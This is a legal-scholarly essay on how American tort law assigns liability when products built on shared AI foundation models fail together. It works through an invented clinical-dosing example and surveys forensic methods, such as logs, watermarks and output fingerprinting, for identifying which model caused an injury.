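# Attributing harm when many products fail through shared AI foundation models

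## What an injured person must prove when many products share a model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use and built into many different products. A few companies train the most capable ones, and far more businesses build on those models instead of training their own. The same model can therefore be used in a clinic's dosing assistant, a bank's help desk and a school's tutoring app, and one flaw in it can harm users of all three in the same week. Such failures are correlated, meaning they occur together across products more often than independent failures would.

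An injured person who wants compensation usually has to bring a tort claim, a private lawsuit that asks a court to make a defendant pay for harm. American tort law is made mostly by judges and differs from state to state, but the plaintiff must ordinarily connect the injury to a particular defendant. Shared models make this harder, because a patient or a bank customer may have no way to find out whose model was running. American courts faced a similar problem with asbestos and with DES, a drug for pregnant women that many companies made.

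The law on AI itself is young. In October 2024 the governing council of the American Law Institute approved work on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the common law influence courts. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two professors leading the drafting, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that courts had not yet decided enough cases for the Institute to restate the law. His list of hard questions included how to allocate responsibility along a supply chain with many layers.

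### From developer to patient

The developer is the company that trains a foundation model and releases or licenses it. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale and is the other professor drafting the Institute's principles, explains training for lawyers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The developer first runs huge quantities of text, most of it from the internet, through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts the next piece of text well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and refuse some requests.

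Most leading developers keep their models' weights private. Other businesses send queries to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can monitor that traffic or cut it off. Some developers instead publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's servers.

A deployer is a business that builds a foundation model into a product or uses it on others. Deployers usually adapt the model by writing standing instructions for it, connecting it to databases and sometimes training a modified copy on their own material. Two products that share a model can therefore behave differently, and a wrong answer may come from the model, the deployer's changes, or a combination of the two.

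Suppose a software firm licenses a model, links it to patients' records and sells the result to clinics as an assistant. A nurse asks the assistant what dose to give, then injects the patient. The firm and the clinic are both deployers, but the patient has met only the nurse.

### The elements of a claim

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the injury, and that the patient suffered a kind of damage that courts compensate.

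Proving a duty of care is rarely the obstacle when the injury is physical. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property, and that a company owes it to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger, even without a contract. The patient can therefore sue a developer they never dealt with directly.

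Breach means a failure to take reasonable care. For example, a developer might release a model without testing it on medical questions, or test it and ignore the results. Courts give weight to industry standards and safety statutes when judging what was reasonable. Proving such a failure costs money. Ramakrishnan proposes that a plaintiff who shows a clear malfunction should be able to reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

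A plaintiff can sometimes sue under products liability instead of negligence, and prove a defect in the product rather than a breach of duty. Everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for the defect, which would include both the software firm and the developer. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 the trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated a chatbot as a product, while a California court had refused in 2023 to treat social media platforms that way. Ramakrishnan adds that products liability covers only sale or distribution, and almost certainly excludes a developer that publishes open weights with no commercial motive.

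The usual test of factual causation is the "but-for" test. The 2002 and 2003 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* defines conduct as a factual cause of harm when the harm would not have occurred without it. The plaintiff must prove that this is more likely than not, which lawyers often translate as a likelihood above fifty percent (Robertson 2009).

A negligence claim can fail early if the only loss is financial, because the economic loss rule often bars recovery. Justice Cuéllar (2019), in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, applied the rule for California's highest court after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove many residents out of a suburb for months. Local businesses sued the gas company for lost income, but they alleged no injury to people or property and recovered nothing. The court reasoned that the financial effects of an accident spread with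 no natural stopping point. The rule's main exception covers a plaintiff whom a transaction was meant to benefit, such as an heir who loses an inheritance through a notary's mistake.

The economic loss rule does not stop a patient hospitalized by a wrong dose from claiming lost wages along with medical bills. It would probably bar a clinic's claim for bookings lost because its assistant was offline. If the two sides have a contract, its terms may settle the matter anyway. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that, in Delta Air Lines' suit over a software failure, the supplier relied on clauses that cap its liability, while Delta argued that the economic loss rule did not apply.

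Scholars disagree about how well these elements fit AI. The abstract of *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) lists difficulties of proof among the main obstacles to holding developers and deployers responsible. Abraham and Sharkey are more confident in *Untangling AI Liability*. They argue that courts can handle much of the work with conventional rules, because a judge can ask whether a company acted reasonably, or whether a design was defective, without looking inside the model. Their argument works well for breach and defect but less well for causation, because a court may be sure that several designs were unreasonable and still not know which one injured the patient.

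### Three questions about causation

To decide whether a defendant caused an injury, a court must answer three separate questions: whether this kind of failure can cause this kind of harm and did so here, whose model failed, and whether that developer's carelessness made any difference to the outcome. Answering one does not help answer the others. The distinction comes from the American Law Institute's commentary on toxic substance cases, which appears in Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation*. According to the commentary, such categories are ways to organise the evidence, and a plaintiff with good overall proof of causation need not address each one separately.

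**Can this failure cause this harm?** *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, defines general causation as whether an exposure can cause injury in anyone. Specific causation is whether it injured this plaintiff. Nobody needs a study to link a broken leg to a car crash. Causation is harder to prove after an overdose, because the patient may already have been ill and the defendant will blame the illness.

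Courts often reason from group figures here. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 similar patients suffer kidney failure on the correct dose, and 25 in every 1,000 do on the excessive one. The overdose accounts for 15 of those 25 cases, so the chance that it injured any one of the 25 is 60 percent. In general, the chance is 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* is the risk on the wrong dose divided by the risk on the correct one. The chance exceeds one half when *R* exceeds 2. In its commentary, the Institute accepts this reasoning when the study is sound and the plaintiff resembles its subjects, but rejects a doubled risk as a fixed requirement because other evidence about the patient can raise or lower the chance.

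A careless defendant is not liable to everyone hurt by similar carelessness. Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* describes a driver named Cannon who hit another car at a stop sign. A passenger injured at the same stop sign by a different, unidentifiable driver could not recover from Cannon. Similarly, a patient cannot recover from developer A merely because A's model is unsafe, if the dose that injured the patient may well have come from developer B's model.

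**Did the carelessness matter?** Suppose the patient proves that A's model gave the dose and that A skipped a round of testing. The patient must still show that the testing would have made a difference, for example by leading A to correct the flaw or hold the model back. Ramakrishnan uses the scholars' term for this, "tortious-aspect causation". Some claims fail on this point. In a case reprinted in CALI's *Negligence*, a man had an accident at a county waste transfer station that had no sign warning of the danger. The court found no causal link between the missing sign and the accident because the danger was obvious and the plaintiffs were fully aware of it.

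Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that AI developers will often escape liability because models are so opaque that a plaintiff may be unable to connect a missing test with a particular malfunction. He therefore wants courts to impose strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took all due care. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the proof they require. When a manufacturer gives no warning, many courts presume that the user would have heeded one. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), reasoning that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court may find that the negligence caused it.

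Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument on this question, because a developer releasing an untested model that then fails in just the way testing is meant to catch looks much like Calabresi's case. But neither position helps a patient who cannot name the developer. Under strict liability, that patient would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the carelessness made a difference, but would still not know whose model gave the dose.

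### Four patterns of shared failure

Shared failures differ in how much of this they leave in doubt, and the simplest pattern is one known model inside many products. The nearest parallel outside AI is Delta's suit against CrowdStrike, whose faulty security software update spread to its customers in July 2024. Delta cancelled 7,000 flights. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue much of its suit. Delta knew whom to sue, though it still had plenty to prove. The same is true in the chatbot cases. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company defended its testing of the model, GPT-4o, in its answer and pointed to the boy's earlier mental illness. The parties disputed breach and what caused the death.

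If a thousand people have the same complaint about one known model, each has an ordinary claim against its developer, and no special rule about unknown defendants is needed. The claims may be expensive to try, and the developer may not be able to pay them all.

Proving causation is different when the injury came from one of several models and nobody can say which. For instance, the software firm may have sent queries to different developers at different times and kept no record. Oliphant (2016) discusses the textbook case, in which two hunters fire and nobody can tell whose gun the shot came from. Neither hunter is the cause on the balance of probabilities, because the chance for each is no better than even. With four equally likely developers, the chance for each is one in four. Every defendant therefore wins, although one of them must have caused the harm. American courts have two main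 exceptions for such cases. Under alternative liability, when only one of a few wrongdoers can have caused the injury, each must disprove causation. Under market-share liability, each maker pays in proportion to its sales.

A third possibility is that several models share a flaw that comes from their training data. Developers use much of the same text from the internet, and Ramakrishnan notes that they increasingly add synthetic data, which foundation models generate. If a widely copied web page gives ten times the proper dose of a children's drug, four developers who have never dealt with one another can each train that error into their models. How often separate models make the same errors is an empirical question.

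A common origin makes it easier to prove that the failure was real and that a careful developer could have caught it, but the patient must still name the developer. It may also give each developer a new defence. If the patient argues that proper testing would have led A to hold its model back, A can reply that the clinic would then have bought B's model, which had the same flaw, and given the patient the same dose. This defence fails if proper testing would have led A to correct the error and release a sound model, so the patient's lawyers will want to choose carefully which precaution they say A should have taken. If every candidate model learned the error from the data of one careless, identifiable supplier, that supplier would be a better defendant than the developers, because the patient could sue it without knowing which model passed the error on.

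In the last pattern, several models contribute to one injury. Some medical products use one model to transcribe the consultation, another to work out the dose and a third to check it. If the transcription gets the patient's weight wrong and the checker misses the mistake, the injury would not have happened without both failures. The patient can then hold the developers of both the transcription and checking models liable, provided each was careless, because under the Institute's draft a defendant's conduct need only be one of the factual causes of the harm. If either error would have been enough alone, neither passes the but-for test, and the Institute has a separate rule for such multiple sufficient causes. It is hard to prove that a given model contributed at all, and then to divide the damages.

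The exceptional doctrines are therefore useful mainly when the model is unknown, when several models share the flaw, or when several models contributed to the harm.

### Who pays when several defendants are liable

When a court finds more than one defendant liable for the same loss, it needs a rule for how much the plaintiff can collect from each. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole loss from any one defendant, who must then seek contribution from the others. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the plaintiff bears any share that can't be collected.

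Suppose a patient has lost $100,000, and a jury assigns 75 percent of the responsibility to the developer and 25 percent to the software firm that built the assistant. The firm is bankrupt and can pay nothing. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full $100,000 from the developer, which is left with a $25,000 claim against the firm that it cannot collect. Under several liability, the patient collects only $75,000. The two rules differ in who bears the risk that a defendant cannot pay, and American states do not all use the same one. Under either rule, the patient must first prove that each defendant is liable.

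### The dosing example

This case and its numbers are invented. Four developers, A, B, C and D, supply the models behind the assistants that clinics use to work out drug doses. The developers handle different shares of the traffic, and their models give dangerous doses at different rates. These rates are relative to A's, so B's model fails twice as often per query as A's, and D's fails four times as often as A's.

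| Developer | Share of queries | Relative rate of dangerous doses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 |
| B | 30% | 2 |
| C | 20% | 1 |
| D | 10% | 4 |

Dangerous doses injure 1,000 patients, each of whom loses $100,000 in medical costs and earnings, for a total of $100 million. The economic loss rule does not bar recovery because these losses result from bodily injury. Suppose also that the overdose caused each injury, that all four developers were careless in testing, and that careful testing would have prevented the harm. The only remaining dispute is which model was involved.

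Investigators can prove which model gave the dose for 600 of the patients. These traced injuries total $60 million, and each patient has an ordinary claim against a known developer. No such proof exists for the other 400. A handles the most queries, but its 40 percent share falls short of the required more than half. Adjusting the shares for different failure rates changes the order of the four developers but puts none of them above half. Under the ordinary rules, all 400 patients lose against all four developers and bear the $40 million of harm themselves.

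## Identifying the model behind an injury

The 400 untraced patients in the dosing example lose their cases because nobody can name the model that gave them the dose. Before a court considers relaxing the rules for them, it will want to know how hard anyone has tried to identify the model. The best evidence is a record made at the time. Without one, an investigator can search the text for a watermark, query the product that gave the answer, or compare the text with the typical wording of each candidate model.

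### Logs and version histories

An investigator would start with the software firm that built the assistant. Each time a nurse asks for a dose, the firm's server sends a request to a developer's API and receives an answer with technical details. A useful log records the time, the model's name, the firm's standing instructions, the nurse's question and the reply. Collecting such details costs little. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) spent about $34 on queries to gather 326,047 very short replies from 165 models, and recorded the time, host and reported model name for each.

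The developer's servers hold much of the same information for any model it offers through an API. If the firm has lost its log, the developer's billing records may still show which model the firm was paying for that week. American courts can order companies to hand over such records before trial, and the European Union's 2024 product liability directive gives courts there a similar power. But these records may already be gone. A court can penalise a party for destroying evidence after it had reason to expect a lawsuit, but a routine policy of deleting logs after 30 days is usually lawful, and kidney damage from an overdose may be discovered long after that.

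Even a complete log can name the wrong model, because it records the model the firm requested, and a different one may have answered. Many businesses reach models through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several companies that host the model. A host that secretly substitutes a cheaper model keeps the difference in price. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 hosted versions of 13 open-weight models and found that 92 behaved like the model they were listed as. One host was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so a patient who relied on a deployer's log would have sued the wrong developer. Parikh traces another mismatch to a reasoning setting and leaves the other two unexplained.

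Smaller departures are more common. Bruckner compared hosts offering the same model and found that 10 of 34 pairs gave answers that differed about as much as those of different models. Hosts often compress a model to run it more cheaply, which can change the answers it gives under the same name. In Parikh's audit, 22 versions differed measurably from other hosts' versions, but 18 of them were still recognisably the model on the label. These differences still matter to the patient, because a host that compressed a sound model badly may be a better defendant than the model's developer.

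The investigator also has to establish which version of the model was running. A name ending in "latest" may refer to different models from month to month, so someone must check the date of the injury against the developer's release history to learn which version's testing is in dispute. The software firm must also reconstruct its own changes, such as new instructions, a fine-tuned copy, or a rule that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. If the firm switched between A and B several times a day and kept only its monthly invoices, the records can show only that the model came from one of those two developers.

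The firm's log may omit some of the text the model received. Developers charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, so a large bill for a short question suggests that someone added text to it. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. The extra text was the same every time, but its contents were not visible, and either the developer or OpenRouter could have added it.

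Repeating the nurse's question to see which model makes the same mistake provides only limited evidence. Models choose words partly at random, and their answers can still vary with that randomness turned off, because a server groups requests differently as its load changes. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different replies in 1,000 attempts at the setting meant to remove randomness.

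A developer that publishes open weights has no server records of how others use them. If a clinic runs its own copy, the evidence is on the clinic's computers. A surviving copy of the weights file is excellent evidence because an investigator can compare it directly with the published weights. If someone deletes that file, the developer has no usage records to replace it.

### Watermarks

If the logs are gone, the text itself may still help identify the model. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which come from a model's own characteristics, from watermarks, which someone usually embeds on purpose. In a common scheme for watermarking text, the software uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words at every step, then makes the model more likely to choose favoured ones, without readers noticing. An investigator with the key can count the favoured words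 and calculate how likely that many would be by chance. If each of the four developers in the dosing example used its own key, the investigator could try each key on the assistant's answer.

Watermarking works only if developers adopt it and let the investigator check the text against their keys. *AEyeDE* (2026) also lists later editing and paraphrasing as continuing problems, although the evidence on paraphrasing is mixed. In one experiment in *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a standard watermark remained largely intact after a strong paraphrasing model reworded human and AI texts.

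For an injured patient, the bigger problem is that the text is often short. An instruction to give 5 mg every eight hours has too few words for a surplus of favoured ones to be meaningful, and a firm that extracts the number and displays it on its own form discards the rest of the text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually skip the watermarking step. Images have more room for a watermark. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026) recommend watermarks for fake sexual images of real people in *Deepfake Liability*, but concede that a determined user may remove them and that some companies might leave them out to attract customers.

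### Testing the product and its text

An investigator who still has access to the assistant can question it. Parikh's method uses everyday requests such as "Name a sound", with an instruction to reply in one word. Most models give the same few popular answers, but each also has its own tendencies. Asked for a smell, one may keep answering "petrichor" where most answer "lavender". The investigator first puts every question to each candidate several times and records how often each answer comes up. The investigator then questions the unknown model, multiplies the recorded frequencies of its answers for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest product. Suppose A's model answers "petrichor" 60 percent of the time and B's 5 percent. A single "petrichor" then favours A by 12 to 1, and the evidence accumulates quickly over forty answers.

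In Parikh's trials, forty answers were enough to identify the right model among 94 in 92.5 percent of cases, whereas guessing would succeed in 1.1 percent. Deployers almost always give a model standing instructions, and even a one-line instruction lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Asking 31 questions four times each still gave 91 to 94 percent accuracy under such instructions. The audit of hosts cost $7.20 in total.

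Bruckner tests whether a model is the one on the label by asking it for things such as a random number or a favourite colour. When the threshold for a match is set so that the test rejects correctly labelled models at the same rate as it accepts mislabelled ones, both error rates are 7.3 percent.

The main difficulty in a lawsuit is that these tests identify the model running today, which does not help if the firm changed developers after the accident. Parikh's method also chooses from a fixed list, so it will give any model missing from the list another model's name.

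If anyone saved the original answer, its text dates from the accident. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system called ATLAS on text from five model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. It estimates how likely each family is to produce each successive word of a passage and picks the family that fits best. On passages of roughly 90 to 220 words, it was right 99.7 percent of the time when the subjects and model versions matched its training. Accuracy fell to 84.3 percent for newer versions of the same families, and to 74.3 percent when both versions and subjects were new. The lower figures are more realistic for a lawsuit, since a classifier will rarely have trained on dosing advice from the version in question.

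Rewriting the text reduces accuracy more. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026), a classifier choosing among eight model families was right 81 percent of the time on the original text. After a language model paraphrased the text and the researchers removed its formatting and punctuation, accuracy fell to 56 percent, where guessing would give 12.5. Telling two Llama models apart was harder still, with accuracy of 61 to 72 percent where guessing would give 50. *When New Generators Arrive* (2026) reports a steeper drop after paraphrasing, from 90 percent to 26, and a recovery to 60 after training designed to resist such rewriting.

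These results come mostly from ordinary prose. Modarres and colleagues found that their classifiers did much worse on tasks that left little freedom in the wording, and there is almost no freedom in how to state a dose. The method should work better on a long conversation than on a number displayed on a clinic's screen.

### Copies and descendants

Sometimes the investigator knows which model gave the answer but not where it came from. A deployer may have downloaded open weights, fine-tuned them on its own data and renamed the result. The original developer may still be responsible if the flaw was already in the weights it released.

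*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected offspring and counts the matching answers. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the tester runs the same comparison with models known to be unrelated and checks whether the suspected parent matches significantly more often than the closest of them. Heavy fine-tuning makes the relationship harder to detect. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), tests that use only a model's outputs are less reliable than tests that examine its weights, so a plaintiff has good reason to ask the court for access to the weights.

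Shortcuts for identifying a model have worked poorly. Related models usually split text into tokens in the same way, so *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) compared how many tokens different services counted for the same prompts. The method made no mistakes during development, but on new cases it gave a usable reading only half the time, and even then it recognised only half of the related pairs. Bruckner's method, which uses one-word answers, assigned a model to the right family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

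A close match can also be hard to interpret. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 behaved most like Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and Bruckner's data showed the same match. Parikh points out that similar answers do not prove that one model came from the other.

Companies can also train a new model (the student) on the answers of another model (the teacher), which is called distillation. ATLAS identified the known teacher of every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tried. That is useful to a developer that suspects copying, but it could mislead an injured patient, because text that resembles A's may have come from another company's model that learned from A's. Adding the student to the list of candidates helps. Modarres and colleagues told teacher from student with 75 to nearly 100 percent accuracy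 across three pairs.

### Why the error may not identify its source

The wrong dose is evidence of which model recommended it. If only one of four possible models ever recommends ten times the proper amount, the mistake identifies the developer. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed on average 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate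 models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. This last finding is the most troubling for a court, because makers of medical products will tend to choose accurate models.

The same researchers simulated a job market to see how shared errors affect one person. Each firm used a language model to rank the applicants' résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, the chance that all of them would reject a given applicant would be 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been poor candidates. Similarly, if one model gets a patient's unusual condition wrong, the others may too, and the error is then weak evidence of which model the clinic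 was using.

Older experiments give reason not to assume that a shared component always produces shared failures. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often every system failed the same person and divided that by the rate expected if failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10 percent of people, both would be expected to fail the same 1 percent, so an observed 3 percent gives a ratio of 3. The ratio was generally higher when simple classifiers were trained on identical records than when they were trained on separate records from the same source.

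Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how much systems' failures overlapped. On photographs of faces, systems trained from scratch overlapped more in their failures than systems built on a shared model, CLIP. Training only a final layer on top of the unchanged shared model produced more overlap than fine-tuning all of it. These models were tiny by current standards, but two clinics' products could still differ in the same way today if one firm fine-tuned A's model and the other did not.

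Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, in versions since superseded, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. The average was 0.78 when questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training were left out. Spiro lists overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not separate their effects. Human forecasters showed a similar pattern of bias before ChatGPT existed, so the models may have learned it from human writing. However, that comparison uses only five categories of question.

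The correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who know nothing and answer 50 percent to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

Models can make the same mistake because they learned it from a common source or because the question is hard for all of them. Kim and colleagues accept that their measure does not fully separate these explanations, since some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to the right one. The difference matters in court because a developer whose model failed on a very hard question can argue that no reasonable amount of testing would have fixed it.

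*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by the data from errors caused by chance in training. If a developer could train the same model many times, a chance error would appear in some runs and not others as the random settings changed, while an error caused by the data would persist until the developer used fresh data. If the error persisted even then, the question the model got wrong would be hard for that training method.

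One of their examples is a rare group missing from the training data by chance. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a condition that requires a lower dose, and a dataset covers 10,000 patients. The chance that it includes nobody with the condition is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, about 37 percent. If four developers train on that dataset, there is a 37 percent chance that none of their models was trained on a patient with the condition. If each developer instead uses an independent dataset of the same size, the chance falls to 0.37<sup>4</sup>, about 2 percent.

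Examining the wrong answer is more practical than retraining a leading model several times, which nobody is likely to do for one lawsuit. Four models that all recommend 50 mg when the right dose is 5 mg may each have misplaced the decimal point independently. But if all four recommend 37 mg, and a widely copied web page does too, they probably learned the figure there.

### How far the evidence moves the odds

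The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears when A is responsible than when another developer is. In the dosing example, multiplying each developer's share of queries by its failure rate gives 40 for A, 60 for B, 20 for C and 40 for D, a total of 160. A's model therefore gives 40 of every 160 dangerous doses, or 25 percent. This risk-weighted share is a reasonable starting probability that A's model caused an untraced injury. If the untraced injuries are a fair sample of all the injuries, A's model would have injured about 100 of the 400 untraced patients. But if A keeps better records than its rivals, fewer of its injuries go untraced, and the starting probability should be lower.

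Suppose a test comes back positive for A in 90 percent of the cases where A's model gave the dose, and in 5 percent of the cases where another model did. Among the 400 patients, it is positive for 90 of A's 100 and for 15 of the other 300. A's model caused 90 of these 105 injuries, or about 86 percent. All 105 patients could now argue that A more likely than not caused their injuries. If they won, A would pay for 15 injuries that other models caused, and the 10 patients whom A's model injured but the test missed would still have no proof against A.

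Now suppose the only evidence is the mistake itself. A's model gives a particular wrong answer in 80 percent of its failures, and the other models give it in 60 percent of theirs. Of the 400 patients, 80 of A's and 180 of the others received that answer, so the probability that A's model was behind a given patient's injury is 80 out of 260, or about 31 percent. A lawyer could truthfully tell the jury that A's model usually fails this way, even though this evidence raises the probability by only about six points, from 25 percent.

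The probability that model A is responsible, given the evidence, is *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the probability before considering the evidence, *t* is how often the evidence appears when A is responsible, and *f* is how often it appears when A is not. If *p* is 25 percent, the new probability exceeds 50 percent only if *t* is more than three times *f*.

By that standard, even a mediocre test of the text might be enough. The classifier in Modarres and colleagues was right 56 percent of the time on paraphrased and stripped text. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the other seven families, it would wrongly identify any given one about 6 percent of the time, and a result identifying A would raise the probability from 25 to about 75 percent. But mistakes are not spread evenly, and in *When New Generators Arrive* they clustered among a few closely related models. If B's model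 is the one most like A's, the court needs to know how often the test confuses those two. It should also be wary of combining several tests of the same passage, because one misleading phrase may have caused the same error in all of them.

### Who gains from missing records

The companies that might be liable decide whether to create and keep most of these records. Under the ordinary rules, missing records help the developers, because none of them pays for the 400 untraced injuries.

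Ramakrishnan argues that requiring victims to prove which model caused their injury affects how developers release their models. If a criminal uses an open-weight model for a cyberattack, the victims will find it harder to identify the model than if the criminal had used an API, which can log its users. The causation rule therefore favors the riskier kind of release. Under negligence law, a developer has to weigh that advantage against the danger that a jury will find the release itself careless. Under strict liability, the developer's care makes no difference, so that danger doesn't offset the advantage.

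Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for a user who is hiding. It is weaker for a clinic, which isn't hiding and normally knows which model it downloaded. Open weights can also help an investigator, who can run the candidate model at will, whereas a closed model may be unavailable for testing once its developer retires it. A developer that wants to avoid leaving records can keep its API and delete the logs sooner, without publishing anything. Liability may well influence these choices, but Ramakrishnan reasons from incentives and has no data on how much it does.

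Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about safety research. A company that investigates its model's dangers can cite the research as proof of care. But the research also creates evidence that plaintiffs can use to prove causation and to show what the company knew, which can expose the company to punitive damages.

A different liability rule might give AI companies more reason to keep records. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, expects market-share liability to encourage them to document and track their products. Lior gives the idea one sentence, but we can test it with the dosing example. Suppose a court divides the $40 million of untraced losses by share of queries, and a developer with complete records pays only for the injuries its own model caused.

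| Developer | No records, ordinary rules | No records, market-share liability | Complete records, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $16 million | $10 million |
| B | $0 | $12 million | $15 million |
| C | $0 | $8 million | $5 million |
| D | $0 | $4 million | $10 million |

Under the ordinary rules, every developer does better without records. Under market-share liability, A and C save money by keeping them, while B and D, whose models are more dangerous, still do better without. So Lior's prediction holds only for the safer developers. But their records would put pressure on the others. Once A and C have accounted for their own 150 injuries, B's model is responsible for more than half of the remaining 250 (about 150). If the court used risk-weighted shares instead, each developer would expect to pay the same amount with or without records, so saving money would no longer be a reason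 to keep them.

Deployers have a more direct reason to keep logs. The patient knows the clinic and can find the software firm, and if that firm cannot name the model's developer, it may have to face the claim alone.

Courts could also require traceability outright. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would treat software as defective if it lets people make sexual deepfakes of identifiable individuals and provides no way to trace who made them. They suggest watermarks, registered accounts and stored network addresses. They note that the video company Synthesia already keeps a record of every video its users create. They want to find the person who made the deepfake, but the same records would usually identify the model too.

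This argument works for deepfakes because anonymity contributes to the harm. A teenager who knew that the school could trace an image might never make it. A log would not have stopped the nurse from giving the injection, so a court would struggle to find that the missing log caused the overdose. The later patients might have a better case, if records of the early injuries would have led the developer to withdraw the model in time. For the earliest patients, the missing log harmed only their lawsuit, so a separate legal duty to keep records would suit them better than a claim of defective design. Dosing logs contain private medical details, but a company can identify the model from the time, the model version and a request number, without keeping the patient's chart.

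## Shifting the burden of proof among a few suspects

When no surviving evidence shows whose model gave the dose, the patient can still win if the court makes each developer prove that it was not responsible. American courts do this for small groups of wrongdoers under alternative liability, a rule that comes from a case about a hunting accident.

### The quail hunters

On November 20, 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Summers asked the other two to shoot carefully and keep in line, then walked up a hill, so that the three men formed a triangle. Tice flushed a quail, which rose about ten feet and flew between Summers and the others. Both men had a clear view of Summers, 75 yards away, but fired at the bird in his direction. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Tice and Simonson were using the same gauge of shotgun and size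 of shot, so the trial judge could not tell whose pellets they were. The judge found both men negligent and held both liable.

The two hunters appealed, and the Supreme Court of California upheld the judgment in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Most of the damages were for the eye injury, and that pellet could have come from only one gun. Earlier courts had held whole hunting parties liable by treating the hunters as if they had acted together, but the California judges thought this stretched the idea of acting together. They reasoned instead that both men had been negligent toward Summers and had together left him having to show which of them hit him. If one could escape liability for lack of proof, so could the other, and Summers would get nothing. The court therefore required each man to prove that the shot was not his.

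The judges added that defendants are usually better placed than the victim to explain what happened. They compared Summers to the plaintiff in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, a patient injured while unconscious during surgery, who could sue everyone involved without saying who had done what. The hunters probably knew little more than Summers about whose pellet it was, so the comparison fits them poorly. It fits AI developers better because their servers may have logged the request.

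Neither hunter could clear himself, so each was liable for the whole loss. The judges thought making Summers prove how to divide the damages would be just as unfair, and left the two hunters to settle that between themselves.

### What the plaintiff must still prove

Nearly every American state now accepts alternative liability, as Geistfeld (2006) notes in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability*. Connecticut adopted it late, in a case that began when three teenagers explored an abandoned mill in 2012. Each smoked about five cigarettes and threw the butts, still burning, onto the wooden floor. The fire destroyed the mill and a public sewage line in its basement. The town's insurer sued all three but could not show whose cigarette had started the fire, and the trial court dismissed the claim. The Supreme Court of Connecticut revived it in *Connecticut Interlocal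 Risk Management Agency v. Jackson* (2019).

Under that decision, the burden shifts only if the plaintiff proves that every defendant acted negligently and that one of them caused the harm. The plaintiff must also sue everyone who could have caused it, because otherwise the person responsible may not be among the defendants. The defendants must have acted at about the same time and in the same way, so that each created the same risk. The judges thought it unreasonable to make defendants clear themselves unless the likelihood that any one of them caused the harm is "relatively high".

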